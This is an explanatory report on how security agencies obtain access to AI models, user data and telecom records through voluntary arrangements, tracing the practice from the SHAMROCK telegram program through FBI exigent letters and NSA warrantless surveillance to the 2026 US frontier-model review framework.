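# Informal access arrangements between AI developers and security agencies

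## What is an informal access arrangement?

Governments obtain much from technology companies by asking, with no law or court order that obliges the company to agree. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). American telegraph companies shared private messages with the government for about thirty years after 1945. More recently, on August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies sent people to Washington to go over the government's rules for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Taking part is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the rules, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The rules are unclassified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework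 behind closed doors*, 2026).

In an informal access arrangement, a company gives a government agency access that no law or order compels it to give. The access may be based on a request, custom, personal contact or a non-binding agreement. This report is mainly concerned with security agencies, meaning intelligence, military and law enforcement bodies. In the United States, these include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

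Under that definition, an arrangement is informal if the company could refuse it without breaking a law or disobeying an order. A company that is legally free to refuse may still feel that it has little choice. A commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the review scheme, though voluntary on paper, already works as compulsory preapproval.

### What agencies ask for

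Agencies seek models, user data and special capabilities.

Access to a model can mean an account on the company's servers, a copy of the model itself, or a reduced-safeguard version. A reduced-safeguard version has some or all of its refusals and filters removed so testers can see what the model can do without them. Early access matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, because an agency can learn how a model could help attackers before any of them have it. According to Forlini, Google announced on July 21, 2026, that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

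An AI company's user data consists of contents and records. Contents are what people type or upload and the model's responses. Records are facts related to a conversation, such as the account holder's name or connection times. Different legal rules apply to each.

Special capabilities are a looser group. An agency may want the time of a company's engineers, a change to a model's safeguards for its own staff, or early warning of a flaw in widely used software. For example, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury and other departments to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the patches. Early knowledge of a flaw helps whoever has to fix it, but it would also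 help an agency that breaks into foreign systems, so the terms on which a company shares it matter.

A company owns its models and directs its engineers, so it can usually choose to lend either to an agency. But American law forbids many providers from handing over user data unless an exception applies or the government uses legal process.

### The legal instruments

Legal process means a warrant, court order, subpoena or statutory directive that a company must obey or challenge. A judge issues a warrant once investigators show probable cause, which in a criminal case means good reason to believe a search will find evidence of a crime. A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony. Grand juries, prosecutors and some agencies can issue one without a judge's prior approval, and the recipient can ask a court to cancel it.

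Either instrument reaches only what the company holds. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it handed over the account's creation time and the date it last connected, which was all it had. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, a volunteer news site, describes the episode.

A national security letter is a written demand from the FBI for customer records in terrorism and counterintelligence investigations. The FBI can issue one without a judge's prior approval, but can't use it to get the contents of messages. The letter often forbids the company to tell anyone about it.

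The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Ordinarily, the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a yearly certification of the procedures they will follow, and the court approves it or orders changes. The government can then send directives requiring communications providers to help with the collection. A provider can contest a directive before the court, and the court can hold a provider that disobeys its order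 in contempt.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but providers must still comply with existing directives until those expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service recorded a worry that providers might balk in the meantime, partly for fear of losing their protection against lawsuits, but that protection lasts as long as the directives do. A valid directive gives a provider a defense if its customers sue, a defense it may lack if it hands over data as a favor.

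The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes such lawsuits possible. Elana Tyrangiel, then an acting assistant attorney general, told the House Judiciary Committee that section 2702 regulates what providers disclose voluntarily and section 2703 regulates what the government can compel. Under section 2702, as reproduced by FindLaw, a company that offers a communications or computing service to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications to anyone, or customers' records to a government body, unless an exception applies.

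Under the exceptions, a provider may disclose with the user's consent, or where it must do so to protect its own rights or property. It may give the police contents that it came across by accident and that appear to concern a crime. It may also make an emergency disclosure, a voluntary release of data in the good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The exceptions permit these disclosures but do not require them, so a provider that makes one is giving informal access even though a statute regulates the disclosure.

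The Act also lets a provider give records to anyone other than a governmental entity, and it does not generally stop an ordinary buyer from reselling them to an agency. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other organizations call such government purchases the data broker loophole, and in November 2026 they asked Congress to close it.

### Five routes to the same access

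An agency can get what it wants by five routes, which the table lists from most to least formal, starting with legal process. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), mentioned in the table, lets anyone request federal agency records, with exemptions that include classified material and trade secrets.

| Route | Who can compel | What the parties write down | Who outside can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
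| Statute or court order | The government, with a court to enforce the demand | The order, directive or letter, and often the application behind it | A court, if one issues or reviews it; the public only after unsealing or declassification |
| Binding contract | Nobody before signature; afterwards either side can go to court over the terms | The contract, invoices and correspondence | Government auditors and congressional committees; the public through award notices and FOIA |
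| Signed non-binding agreement | Nobody; either side can walk away | The signed text, and usually test plans and findings | Whomever the parties choose to show; the public usually gets an announcement |
| Standing request | Nobody | General terms, and perhaps logs of access | Everyone, if the agency publishes the terms; otherwise only the invited companies |
| Personal contact between staff | Nobody | Emails, messages and calendar entries, if anything | Usually no one, and sometimes not the company's own management |

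An arrangement can be formal without being public. The surveillance court approved the current section 702 certification in March 2026, and its order belongs on the top row. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to declassify and publish the order within fifteen days, but nobody outside the government had read it at the start of December.

Formal access routes produce statistics on their use. Official figures put the number of section 702 targets at 349,823 in 2025, and the FBI counted 7,413 searches of the collected data for Americans' information that year. Informal access produces few such figures. One exception is emergency disclosure, since the attorney general must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from in this way, though this duty doesn't cover data received by other agencies.

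### One request, followed down each route

Suppose the NSA wants to know how well a company's next model can break into computer systems, and the company plans to release it in two months.

If the agency wanted to compel access, it would have trouble finding a suitable legal authority. Warrants and subpoenas serve investigations, and section 702 directives cover the communications of foreign targets. Executive Order 14409 does not help, because under one of its clauses the provisions on frontier models cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense, is a candidate. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to require reports from developers of the largest models. An order under any such law would leave the fullest record of the five routes: the order itself, the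 legal basis the government claimed, and a court file if the company objected.

The agency could instead pay for testing under a contract, which would set the price, the dates, the number of testers and the limits on what they may do with the model. Either party could sue over a breach, and the agency's inspector general could ask for the full contract. A journalist might find a notice of the award, or file a FOIA request and receive pages with the technical and commercial parts blacked out. If the agency classified the contract, the journalist would probably get nothing.

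A signed but non-binding agreement would leave similar records but give no right to sue. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, uses agreements of this kind. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that follows AI regulation, counts five leading developers that have voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, separate from the executive order. If the NSA joined such a test, the records would include the agreement, a test plan and a report of the results. The company could still pull out on the morning of the test, and the records would then show only that it had agreed to take part.

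Executive Order 14409 opened the fourth route, a standing request to all developers of a certain kind of model. A developer asks whether its model counts as a covered frontier model, meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and the director of the NSA decides. If it does, the developer is invited to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, the organizations chosen for early use. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the rules, that the government would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The logs would show who opened the model and when, but would not by themselves show what the testers learned or where they sent their findings. Outsiders could not compare the logs with the rules, because the rules are unpublished.

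On the last route, an NSA analyst phones a former colleague who now works on the company's security team. The colleague sets up an account on which the model doesn't refuse hacking requests, and the analyst spends an afternoon testing it. The agency learns much of what it would have learned from a formal test. The only traces are the phone call, an entry in the company's account system and perhaps a message of thanks. The company's lawyers may never hear of it, and a FOIA officer who searched the agency's files in good faith might find nothing to release.

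### Lawful, public and contractual cases

Informality does not make access illegal. A company may generally show its own model to whomever it likes, and Congress wrote exceptions into the Stored Communications Act so that providers could act without an order in some circumstances. Informal access can also be public. The invitation in Executive Order 14409 is on the public record, and Google announced that it had accepted a similar one. Governments keep compelled access secret at least as often as informal access.

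Informal access can also occur under a signed contract. Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract that the Israeli government split between Google and Amazon. Privacy International's *Big Tech's bind with military and intelligence agencies* reports, based on internal Google documents obtained by the news site The Intercept, that Google set up a "Classified Team" of Israeli nationals with security clearances to receive information that the government could not share with Google itself. Privacy International campaigns against this kind of work, and it is unclear how closely the contract defined the team's duties. But a contract for cloud services can hardly list every question that an official asks a cleared engineer, and the engineer's employer cannot check the answers.

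Microsoft had a related difficulty in 2025, after journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An earlier review had found no evidence of abuse. The company looked again, this time at its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, because it said it would not open a customer's files. It found support for parts of the reporting and cut off some services in September. It was also concerned that some of its employees in Israel had not been fully open with the reviewers.

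## How did telegraph companies share messages for thirty years?

From August 1945 to May 1975, RCA, ITT and Western Union gave the US government copies of international telegrams without a warrant or other legal process. The copies went to Army codebreakers until President Truman created the NSA in 1952, and then to the NSA. Officials called the arrangement SHAMROCK. Most of the evidence comes from a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a chapter of its final report, calls SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans. L. Britt Snider's *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (1999) describes how he pieced the story together as a lawyer on the committee's staff.

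Western Union had done something similar before. A House inquiry into the same telegrams, which led to the Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, went back to 1919, when the codebreaker Herbert Yardley opened a secret office in New York to read foreign diplomatic cables. Yardley later told his publisher that the presidents of Western Union and another company, Postal Telegraph, had agreed to let him have copies. Secretary of State Henry Stimson shut the office in 1929, soon after learning about it.

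During the Second World War, censorship laws required the companies to submit all international traffic to military censors. That requirement was due to end with the war.

### The Army's approach in 1945

On August 18, 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army Signal Security Agency sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies to let it keep photographing foreign governments' telegrams. ITT refused. A Western Union vice president agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed, on condition that the attorney general found the program "not illegal". RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

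The companies risked violating section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, which barred anyone who helped to transmit a message by wire or radio from divulging its contents, or even its existence, outside a few exceptions. One exception allowed disclosure "on demand of other lawful authority", which courts had so far taken to mean some form of official process. The companies' lawyers all advised them not to take part. The chief legal officers of the Army and Navy had given favorable opinions, but the executives doubted that these would hold up in a civil court. They also feared that the communications workers' union, which often reported minor breaches of the rules, might expose a major one.

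The executives were ready to overrule their lawyers if Attorney General Tom Clark promised to protect them. The Church Committee found no record that he did so in 1945. Even so, ITT and Western Union had begun handing over telegrams by September 1, and RCA by October 9. In March 1946 an Army officer wrote that Western Union and RCA had put themselves in "precarious positions", because nobody had established that the work was legal.

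### Promises in place of a law

In 1947 the companies asked the president, the attorney general and the secretary of defense for further assurance that their help was essential to the national interest and that nobody would prosecute them. On December 16, Defense Secretary James Forrestal met representatives of RCA and ITT in Washington and, saying that he spoke for Truman, gave them both assurances, but warned that he could not bind his successors. Western Union's president did not attend, and officials briefed him the following month.

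Forrestal's office also tried to change the law. In June 1948 it asked Congress to amend section 605 so that agencies chosen by the president could obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let the chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. Forrestal's representative then told the chairman that the department did not want a floor debate so late in the session, and the bill died. The effort suggests that defense officials were unsure whether existing law allowed what the companies were doing. One of them nonetheless thought the effort had given the department enough support to keep the companies cooperating.

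In 1949 the companies asked for assurance again, and Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, told them that the president and attorney general approved. The Church Committee found no sign that any company sought such an assurance after that, though SHAMROCK ran for another 26 years.

### How the copies changed hands

Each company worked out its own method. At RCA, the Army first proposed tapping the overseas lines, which the official in charge rejected as unfeasible. It then suggested that RCA's employees pick out the foreign messages, but he did not want them involved. In the end RCA supplied the punched paper tapes of all its international messages, and Army staff sorted them by hand in an office on the company's premises. Sidney Sparks, a former executive vice president of RCA, told the House inquiry that if the company had handed over only selected lines, "everybody and his brother would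 know just exactly what we were doing". To keep the secret from its own staff, RCA therefore also gave the Army its private customers' telegrams, which the Army had not asked for.

ITT agreed to microfilm all its messages and make a second film of the government ones. Western Union insisted that its own employees run the cameras and handle the messages. It supplied the traffic of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country. At about four each morning, an NSA courier collected the film from the transmission floor in New York. Offices in other cities also took part, and company staff in Washington thought they were helping the FBI.

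Sorting by hand limited what the government could learn. Clerks could recognize foreign governments' telegrams by codes in the headings, but there were far too many messages to search by content. One former NSA official remembered "miles and miles and miles of punched tape".

RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and ITT followed around 1965. Couriers borrowed the tapes, and the NSA copied them and usually returned them the same day. At first the couriers travelled daily between New York and the agency's headquarters in Maryland. From November 1966 the CIA rented the NSA an office in lower Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, where the tapes could be copied. The CIA withdrew in 1973 because its general counsel disliked having it run any operation inside the country, and the NSA found an office of its own.

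Once messages were on tape, the NSA's computers could check every one against the agency's selection criteria. By then these included a watch list of American names that other agencies had supplied. From 1967 the list covered antiwar and civil rights activists, and by Snider's account it peaked in 1973 at 600 US citizens. A telegram could now reach an analyst because someone on the list had sent it or was mentioned in it. Neither the NSA nor the companies ever revisited the 1945 terms, which concerned foreign governments.

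Nobody kept a total of the telegrams that analysts read. The NSA estimated that analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month in the last two or three years of the arrangement, and thousands of these went on to other agencies in some form. Church said in a public hearing, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Activities*, that about 90 percent of what the NSA collected came from New York.

The Committee on Government Operations wrote that the NSA read virtually all of Americans' overseas cables in those years. That could be true only if reading includes sorting by computer. The committee counted about 24 million telegrams crossing the country's borders each year, or two million a month. Analysts saw about one in thirteen of them, assuming everything they reviewed was a telegram.

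### Who still knew

None of the three companies could find a written agreement with the NSA or the Army. According to Church, they had decided at the start to keep no documents. In 1946 the Army noted that only two or three people in each company knew of the operation. Their successors were mostly middle managers, who assumed that someone had settled its legality long ago. No company witness could remember senior executives ever reviewing it.

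Western Union's later managers knew little about the arrangement. In 1963 its overseas business became a separate company, Western Union International. One executive recalled finding the NSA's microfilm machine in 1965 and demanding a written request, after which, he said, the NSA took the machine away. But according to NSA documents, a different vice president discovered it in February 1968. When the company asked the courier about the basis for the arrangement, he said he was from the Defense Department and did not know. The copying of messages to one country continued until 1972, when company officials "discovered" it again and stopped it.

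On the government's side, many NSA employees had heard of SHAMROCK, but only the director, the deputy director and one lower-level manager were responsible for it. The first manager held the job from 1952 to 1970 and met company officials twice, briefly. Louis Tordella, deputy director from 1958 to 1974, told Snider that he sometimes heard nothing about the program for years. As far as he knew, no president after Truman was aware of it. He briefed Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in 1973 and was "quite sure" that an earlier secretary, Melvin Laird, had known.

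Nobody renewed SHAMROCK after 1949. It needed no decision to continue, and someone had to notice it before anyone could stop it. In 1970 officials discussed letting the FBI take over the program to gather more on domestic unrest, but the FBI did not want it, and the NSA did not want to endanger its relations with the companies.

The companies never asked whether the NSA was reading their American customers' telegrams, and the NSA never told them. Both sides swore that no money or favors changed hands. In a paper headed "NSA's Version", now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Intelligence* folder, the agency argued that the firms had provided the information freely, without asking about its use, after being assured that legitimate national security purposes required it. When Snider told Tordella that companies that hand over everything give the government the means to use it however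 it likes, Tordella lost his temper and said the companies had only done what the government asked.

### Exposure in 1975

The secret began to come out in May 1975, when the Church Committee received the "family jewels", about 800 pages in which CIA employees had listed possible past abuses. Snider found a mention there of the Manhattan office that the CIA had provided for copying telegrams. The NSA put off his questions for months, then offered to brief only Church and the senior Republican, John Tower. Newspaper stories that summer ended the delay, and in September Tordella spent an afternoon at his home talking to Snider.

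Schlesinger had already ended SHAMROCK on May 15. The NSA's stated reasons were that the program no longer produced much of value and that the risk of exposure had grown. An NSA official who briefed Snider denied that the committee's interest had much to do with the decision.

The fiercest argument was about whether to name the companies. Snider advised against it, arguing that they had acted out of patriotism and that exposure would make other firms refuse to help. President Ford telephoned committee members, and Attorney General Edward Levi came in person to ask them not to publish. Church replied that companies should hesitate, at least long enough to find out whether a request is lawful. The committee voted seven to three for disclosure, and on November 6 Church read out the report, including the companies' names.

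The administration also tried to keep the companies' papers from Congress. When the House inquiry subpoenaed the papers, Ford claimed executive privilege, the president's right to withhold certain information, and Levi asked Western Union International to honor the claim. The company instead handed over an eight-year-old list of NSA targets.

In March 1976, with the Senate report nearly finished, the Defense Department announced that a lower-level NSA employee had been holding a file on SHAMROCK. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives in April. Until then, the committee had dated the program's start to 1947, and Church had said publicly that nobody had ever introduced a bill to legalize it. The 1945 meetings and the 1948 amendment are known only because of these discoveries. Snider found the timing suspicious but had no time left to pursue it.

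His fear that exposure would drive companies away did not come true. He went on to other government posts, among them inspector general of the CIA, and wrote that cooperation had endured, with lawyers more involved and agreements in writing. His account appeared in the CIA's own journal, which is a reason for caution, but here he was admitting that his earlier warning had been wrong. The companies faced lawsuits, and in one related case, *Halkin v. Helms*, the courts accepted the government's claim of secrecy.

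### What Congress covered in 1978, and what it left out

Both inquiries wanted Congress to set limits on the NSA by statute. It never passed the full charter that the Church Committee recommended, but it did pass FISA, which President Carter signed on October 25, 1978. Under the Act, officials needed an order from the new surveillance court for "electronic surveillance", which Congress defined in four parts:

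- using a device inside the United States to acquire the contents of a wire message to or from someone in the country, unless a party to it consented;
- deliberately targeting a known American in the United States, whether the message traveled by wire or radio;
- intentionally acquiring radio messages when the sender and all the intended recipients were in the country;
- using other monitoring devices inside the country, such as hidden microphones.

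The last three applied only where a person could reasonably expect privacy and the police would have needed a warrant. The first also protected a foreign embassy's telegrams, the Army's original target. One exception let the attorney general approve surveillance of lines used only by foreign powers. An official who broke the rules faced up to five years in prison.

Congress also replaced the spoken promises of the 1940s with formal rules. A carrier could now assist with surveillance if it had either a court order or a written certification from the attorney general that the law did not require one, and customers could not sue it for help given on those terms. The certification let the executive branch ask for help without going to a judge, but it had to be specific.

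Much voluntary cooperation stayed outside the Act. The NSA could still collect messages abroad without an order, and could pick up satellite calls with one end overseas, as long as it was not targeting a known American in the United States. Congress also added a clause to the wiretap law that let the government keep gathering foreign intelligence from international communications by any means outside the four-part definition.

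The Act did not clearly cover even SHAMROCK's own method. It defined a wire communication as a message "while it is being carried" by wire or cable, but the NSA had mostly copied messages that the companies had already stored. A lawyer could argue that lending a tape of those messages fell outside the definition.

The Act also did not regulate companies' records about their customers, such as billing records, which Congress first dealt with in detail in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Because FISA was a law about surveillance, a company remained as free as before to lend an agency its equipment or engineers for any other purpose.

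## What did phone companies do for the FBI and NSA after 2001?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American phone companies gave the FBI call records that federal law forbade them to hand over on request. They also gave the NSA calls, emails and records without court orders. The FBI's side is much better known because of *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The office interviewed more than 100 current and former FBI employees, as well as staff from three phone companies. The government treats the companies' names as classified, so the published report calls them Companies A, B and C.

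The records listed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Stored Communications Act let a company give them to the FBI in response to legal process or in an emergency, then defined as an immediate danger of death or serious injury. In a terrorism investigation, the usual legal process was a national security letter. Four people had to approve each letter, the last a senior official who certified in writing that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation. The letters didn't need a court's approval, so FBI staff who went around this procedure were avoiding review by their own managers and lawyers.

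### How phone company staff came to work inside the FBI

In late 2001 the FBI's New York office was tracing the hijackers' calls and wanted records faster than the usual channels supplied them. Companies often sent paper printouts, which someone had to retype. In early 2002 the office signed a contract with Company A, which stationed a fraud analyst there with a terminal connected to the company's databases. He could answer requests at once, including after hours.

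At first the analyst did so only on a grand jury subpoena, which was quick to get because several federal prosecutors worked in the same offices. After the prosecutors moved out, he began to accept a letter stating that the matter was urgent and that a subpoena would follow. An FBI supervisor signed the first such "exigent letter" in November 2002 and regarded it as a placeholder. The New York office did send the subpoenas afterward. The investigators never found out who had drafted or approved the letter.

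Several New York agents then went to Washington to help set up the Communications Analysis Unit, which analyzed phone records for terrorism investigators throughout the FBI. One of Company A's analysts joined them in 2003 and brought the letter with him. The FBI signed contracts with Company C that year and with Company B in 2004, and each company sent one employee.

The phone company staff sat in the same open room as the agents, beside the unit chief's office. Each had an FBI computer, an FBI phone and a separate computer linked to their employer's records. They had FBI email accounts, attended unit meetings and joined the agents for drinks. One Company A analyst kept an email folder called "TEAM USA", and one signed his messages as a member of the unit.

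The arrangement rested on binding contracts about how fast the companies would respond to legal process, but in practice the unit's staff stopped waiting for that process. The only FBI lawyers who read the contracts before late 2006 were procurement specialists. The inspector general wrote that the friendliness would have been unremarkable with proper training and supervision.

### What the letters promised

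Nearly all the unit's letters had the same two sentences. In the first, the FBI asked for records "due to exigent circumstances". In the second, it told the company that subpoenas "have been submitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office" and would arrive as soon as possible.

In most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena, and several of the people who signed the letters knew it. Many of the cases weren't emergencies. Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, told the investigators that "exigent" had meant fast-moving events needing immediate attention, not a threat to life. FBI staff used the letters in fugitive cases and leak inquiries. In one major operation they asked for records on hundreds of numbers linked to a terrorist who was already dead, and the supervisors in charge said the circumstances had not been exigent. Other requests did concern serious plots. The unit's staff were afraid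 of missing one, and an agent who signed 98 letters said his overriding fear was that "something would blow up in the U.S."

The investigators found 722 letters from the unit, written between March 2003 and November 2006 and requesting records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. Company A received 514, Company B 146 and Company C 62. Only 77 letters specified the dates of the records wanted, so the companies often handed over far more than an investigation needed. People outside the unit signed at least 76 more letters, most of them in New York, although Valerie Caproni (2010), then the FBI's general counsel, described the letters as the practice of one headquarters unit in *FBI’s use of Exigent Letters*, a statement to a House subcommittee. The FBI's records were too poor to establish the total number of letters.

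Each side assumed the other had checked the law. Rogers never spoke to a lawyer. He relied on Company A's analyst, who told him that lawyers for the company and the government had approved the letter. When agents complained about the wording, Rogers told them to carry on, and one agent recalled being ordered not to change "a single word". The analyst took the FBI's claims of urgency on trust, saying that "it wasn't my place to police the police". Company staff sometimes wrote the letters, often after supplying the records, and gave them to agents to sign. One analyst had put an icon on his computer desktop that produced the form.

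Company B's employee had long experience of handling subpoenas, and on his second day, in September 2004, he refused the first exigent letter he received. The FBI analyst who brought it was "stunned". The employee then called his supervisor, who told him to honor the letters but make sure the FBI followed up with legal process. In October 2006, on instructions from Company B's lawyers, he began stamping each letter with the legal test for an emergency, and he released nothing until an FBI employee had initialed it. Company B could have insisted on this from the start. He stamped only 13 letters, the last in November.

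### Requests with no letter at all

Often the unit's staff asked for records without a letter. They sent an email, phoned, walked over to the analyst's desk or left a sticky note with numbers on it. They requested records on more than 3,500 numbers this way. One FBI analyst said he made requests this way "close to 100 percent of the time" with Company A, and usually faxed a letter several days later.

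An even quicker method was the "sneak peek". An agent asked whether a company had anything on a number, and an employee looked it up and described the results or invited the agent to read the screen. The answer might include the number of calls, their area codes and how long they lasted. Company A's staff did this daily. Company C's employee counted about 300 sneak peeks, nearly half of the unit's requests to him. Glenn Fine (2010) told the House subcommittee in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that a senior counterterrorism official had compared the service to "having the ATM in your living room". Rogers saw nothing wrong with it because he thought the records belonged to the phone companies. But in November 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that a company may not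 even tell the FBI whether it serves a particular number unless one of the Act's exceptions applies.

Two further services were part of what the companies sold:

- Companies A and C watched "hot numbers" and told the FBI when someone used them. The FBI gave them at least 152 numbers and learned of calls on at least 42, with no legal process before or after. Company C charged a separate monthly fee. Rogers's successor, Bassem Youssef, co-signed its invoices for a year but told the investigators he believed the FBI had never used the service.
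- Company A could also look beyond a target's own number to its "community of interest", or calling circle. Its staff reviewed records for 10,070 numbers this way between 2004 and 2007, mostly without passing anything to the FBI. Agents had also put the request into the standard wording of more than 250 national security letters, and the officials who signed these often didn't realize it was there.

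As the second example suggests, legal process was not much of a check when nobody read it.

The FBI also used the records in applications to the surveillance court. The investigators examined 37 applications connected with the numbers and found five false statements in four sworn declarations. For example, FBI agents had told the court that information came from a national security letter when it came from an exigent letter or a spoken request. The Justice Department considered the errors immaterial to the applications but reported them to the court.

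### Journalists' records

Justice Department rules required the attorney general's approval before anyone subpoenaed a reporter's phone records. In late 2004 an agent investigating a leak to the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* asked the unit only whether the phone companies would have records of certain calls. He had discussed the approval rule with the prosecutor and meant to follow it. But a supervisor in the unit sent Company A an exigent letter for the records. It covered nine numbers, seven of which belonged to the reporters or their papers' bureaus.

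Company A handed over records of 1,627 calls. Three of the calls fell within the seven months that interested the agent. The unit put all the records into a database and emailed them to him, but he said he didn't open the attachments. The records stayed in the database for more than three years, until the inspector general's staff came across the emails in 2008. The FBI then deleted the records, and its director, Robert Mueller, telephoned both editors to apologize.

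In another leak case, an agent gave a Company A analyst a reporter's cell phone number to help the analyst search someone else's records, which the FBI had subpoenaed. The analyst found no contact between the two. Worried that he had missed a call, he searched the reporter's own records without being asked. He then emailed the reporter's number to a supervisor in the unit, and two minutes later Company B's employee was searching for it. Company C's employee searched two days later and noted in his log that the supervisor had asked him to. The inspector general called the searches a clear abuse of authority but did not find that the agent or the prosecutors had asked for them.

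In a third case, a prosecutor copied wording that Company A had suggested into a subpoena without understanding that it could cover reporters' calls. After a colleague explained this to him, he sealed the results. Company A had not supplied everything the wording covered, and the results included no reporters' records.

### Attempts to legalize the requests afterward

The unit could not issue national security letters itself, so after it got the records it had to ask the FBI offices that had wanted them to send a letter. Many offices were slow or didn't reply. The unit kept no list of the missing letters and relied on the phone companies to remind it. In January 2005 Companies B and C listed 188 phone numbers for which they were still waiting for letters, about two-thirds of those they had handled for the unit in 2004. A month later the unit abandoned a new tracking database because staff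 found it cumbersome.

FBI lawyers learned of the practice in December 2004 and did not stop it. One of them advised that exigent letters were acceptable in real emergencies if a national security letter followed within a day or two, although the Act had no such provision. She first saw the text of an exigent letter in May 2006, when she changed it to promise a national security letter instead of a subpoena and let the unit keep using it. The practice had become so routine that a 2004 training video shows a member of the unit who already has the records asking a colleague elsewhere for a national security letter "to cover the books".

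On May 17, 2006, the inspector general's staff questioned the same lawyer about exigent letters for the first time, and she told Youssef that day. The next day one of his supervisors asked Companies B and C what was still outstanding. Soon afterward the supervisor had a senior official sign a single national security letter, dated May 12, to Company B for 192 numbers. By October the FBI had issued eleven of these "blanket" letters, including one to Company A for 700 numbers.

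None of them could make the earlier disclosures lawful, because the Act did not allow legal process to apply retroactively. None mentioned that the FBI already had the records, and the usual memorandum explaining why the records were relevant was missing. More than a hundred of Company A's 700 numbers came from criminal or domestic terrorism cases, in which the FBI could not use national security letters.

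### Who answered for it

The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes official misconduct, declined to charge anyone. The inspector general held every level of the FBI partly responsible, from its senior leadership to the agents who signed, and left any discipline to the bureau. When he testified in April 2010, the FBI was still considering discipline. Its disciplinary office had by then decided one narrow issue, taking no action over national security letters signed by acting officials who may have lacked the authority.

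The FBI's practices changed more than the careers of the people involved. The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007, the month the inspector general first reported on them, and the last phone company employees had left the unit by the end of January 2008. The FBI also deleted the records for nearly a fifth of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

After reading a draft of the 2010 report, however, FBI officials argued that the FBI could have obtained some of the records in national security cases without legal process or an emergency. Nobody at the FBI had relied on this theory while the letters were in use, and the theory's details are classified. The Office of Legal Counsel agreed that companies could voluntarily disclose certain call records under certain circumstances. Fine warned that voluntary disclosure had none of the safeguards Congress had attached to national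 security letters, and asked Congress to look into it. The FBI replied that it did not then intend to use the full authority.

### The NSA's warrantless program

On October 4, 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect, without an order from the surveillance court, the contents of international calls and emails that it connected with terrorism. The agency also collected records of calls and internet messages in bulk, many of them for contacts between people inside the United States. The *New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005.

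The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) described the companies' role in a classified working draft dated March 24, 2009. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the draft in 2013. Congress had ordered the review, and its stated objectives included examining what the agency had told private companies. According to the draft, two companies offered help before the president had signed any authorization. Staff at one had noticed odd calling patterns around September 11 and wanted to hand over call records. The NSA had no authority to take them and suggested that the company try the FBI.

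Once it had the president's authorization, the NSA approached three companies it already had secret relationships with. Through them it could reach about 81 percent of the international calls entering and leaving the country. The companies began sending the agency the contents of calls and emails in October 2001 and records in November. The NSA did not ask local phone companies, because most of their traffic was domestic.

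NSA staff told the companies that taking part was voluntary, and knew that some might consider the legal risk too great. One company asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the program was legal, but stayed out because of the liability. When another company's lawyer wanted to consult an outside law firm, the NSA ended the talks because it decided the company's help wasn't worth letting more people into the secret.

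The companies that took part received letters at regular intervals, a firmer assurance than the spoken promises of the SHAMROCK years. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the letters and reported in 2007 that all of them said the president had authorized the work, and all but one said the attorney general had found it lawful. The exception came after the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify the program in March 2004. It covered less than sixty days, and in it the NSA cited the president's counsel, Alberto Gonzales, instead of the attorney general. Gonzales, who later became attorney general, told investigators it had been important for people at the companies to know that the attorney general approved.

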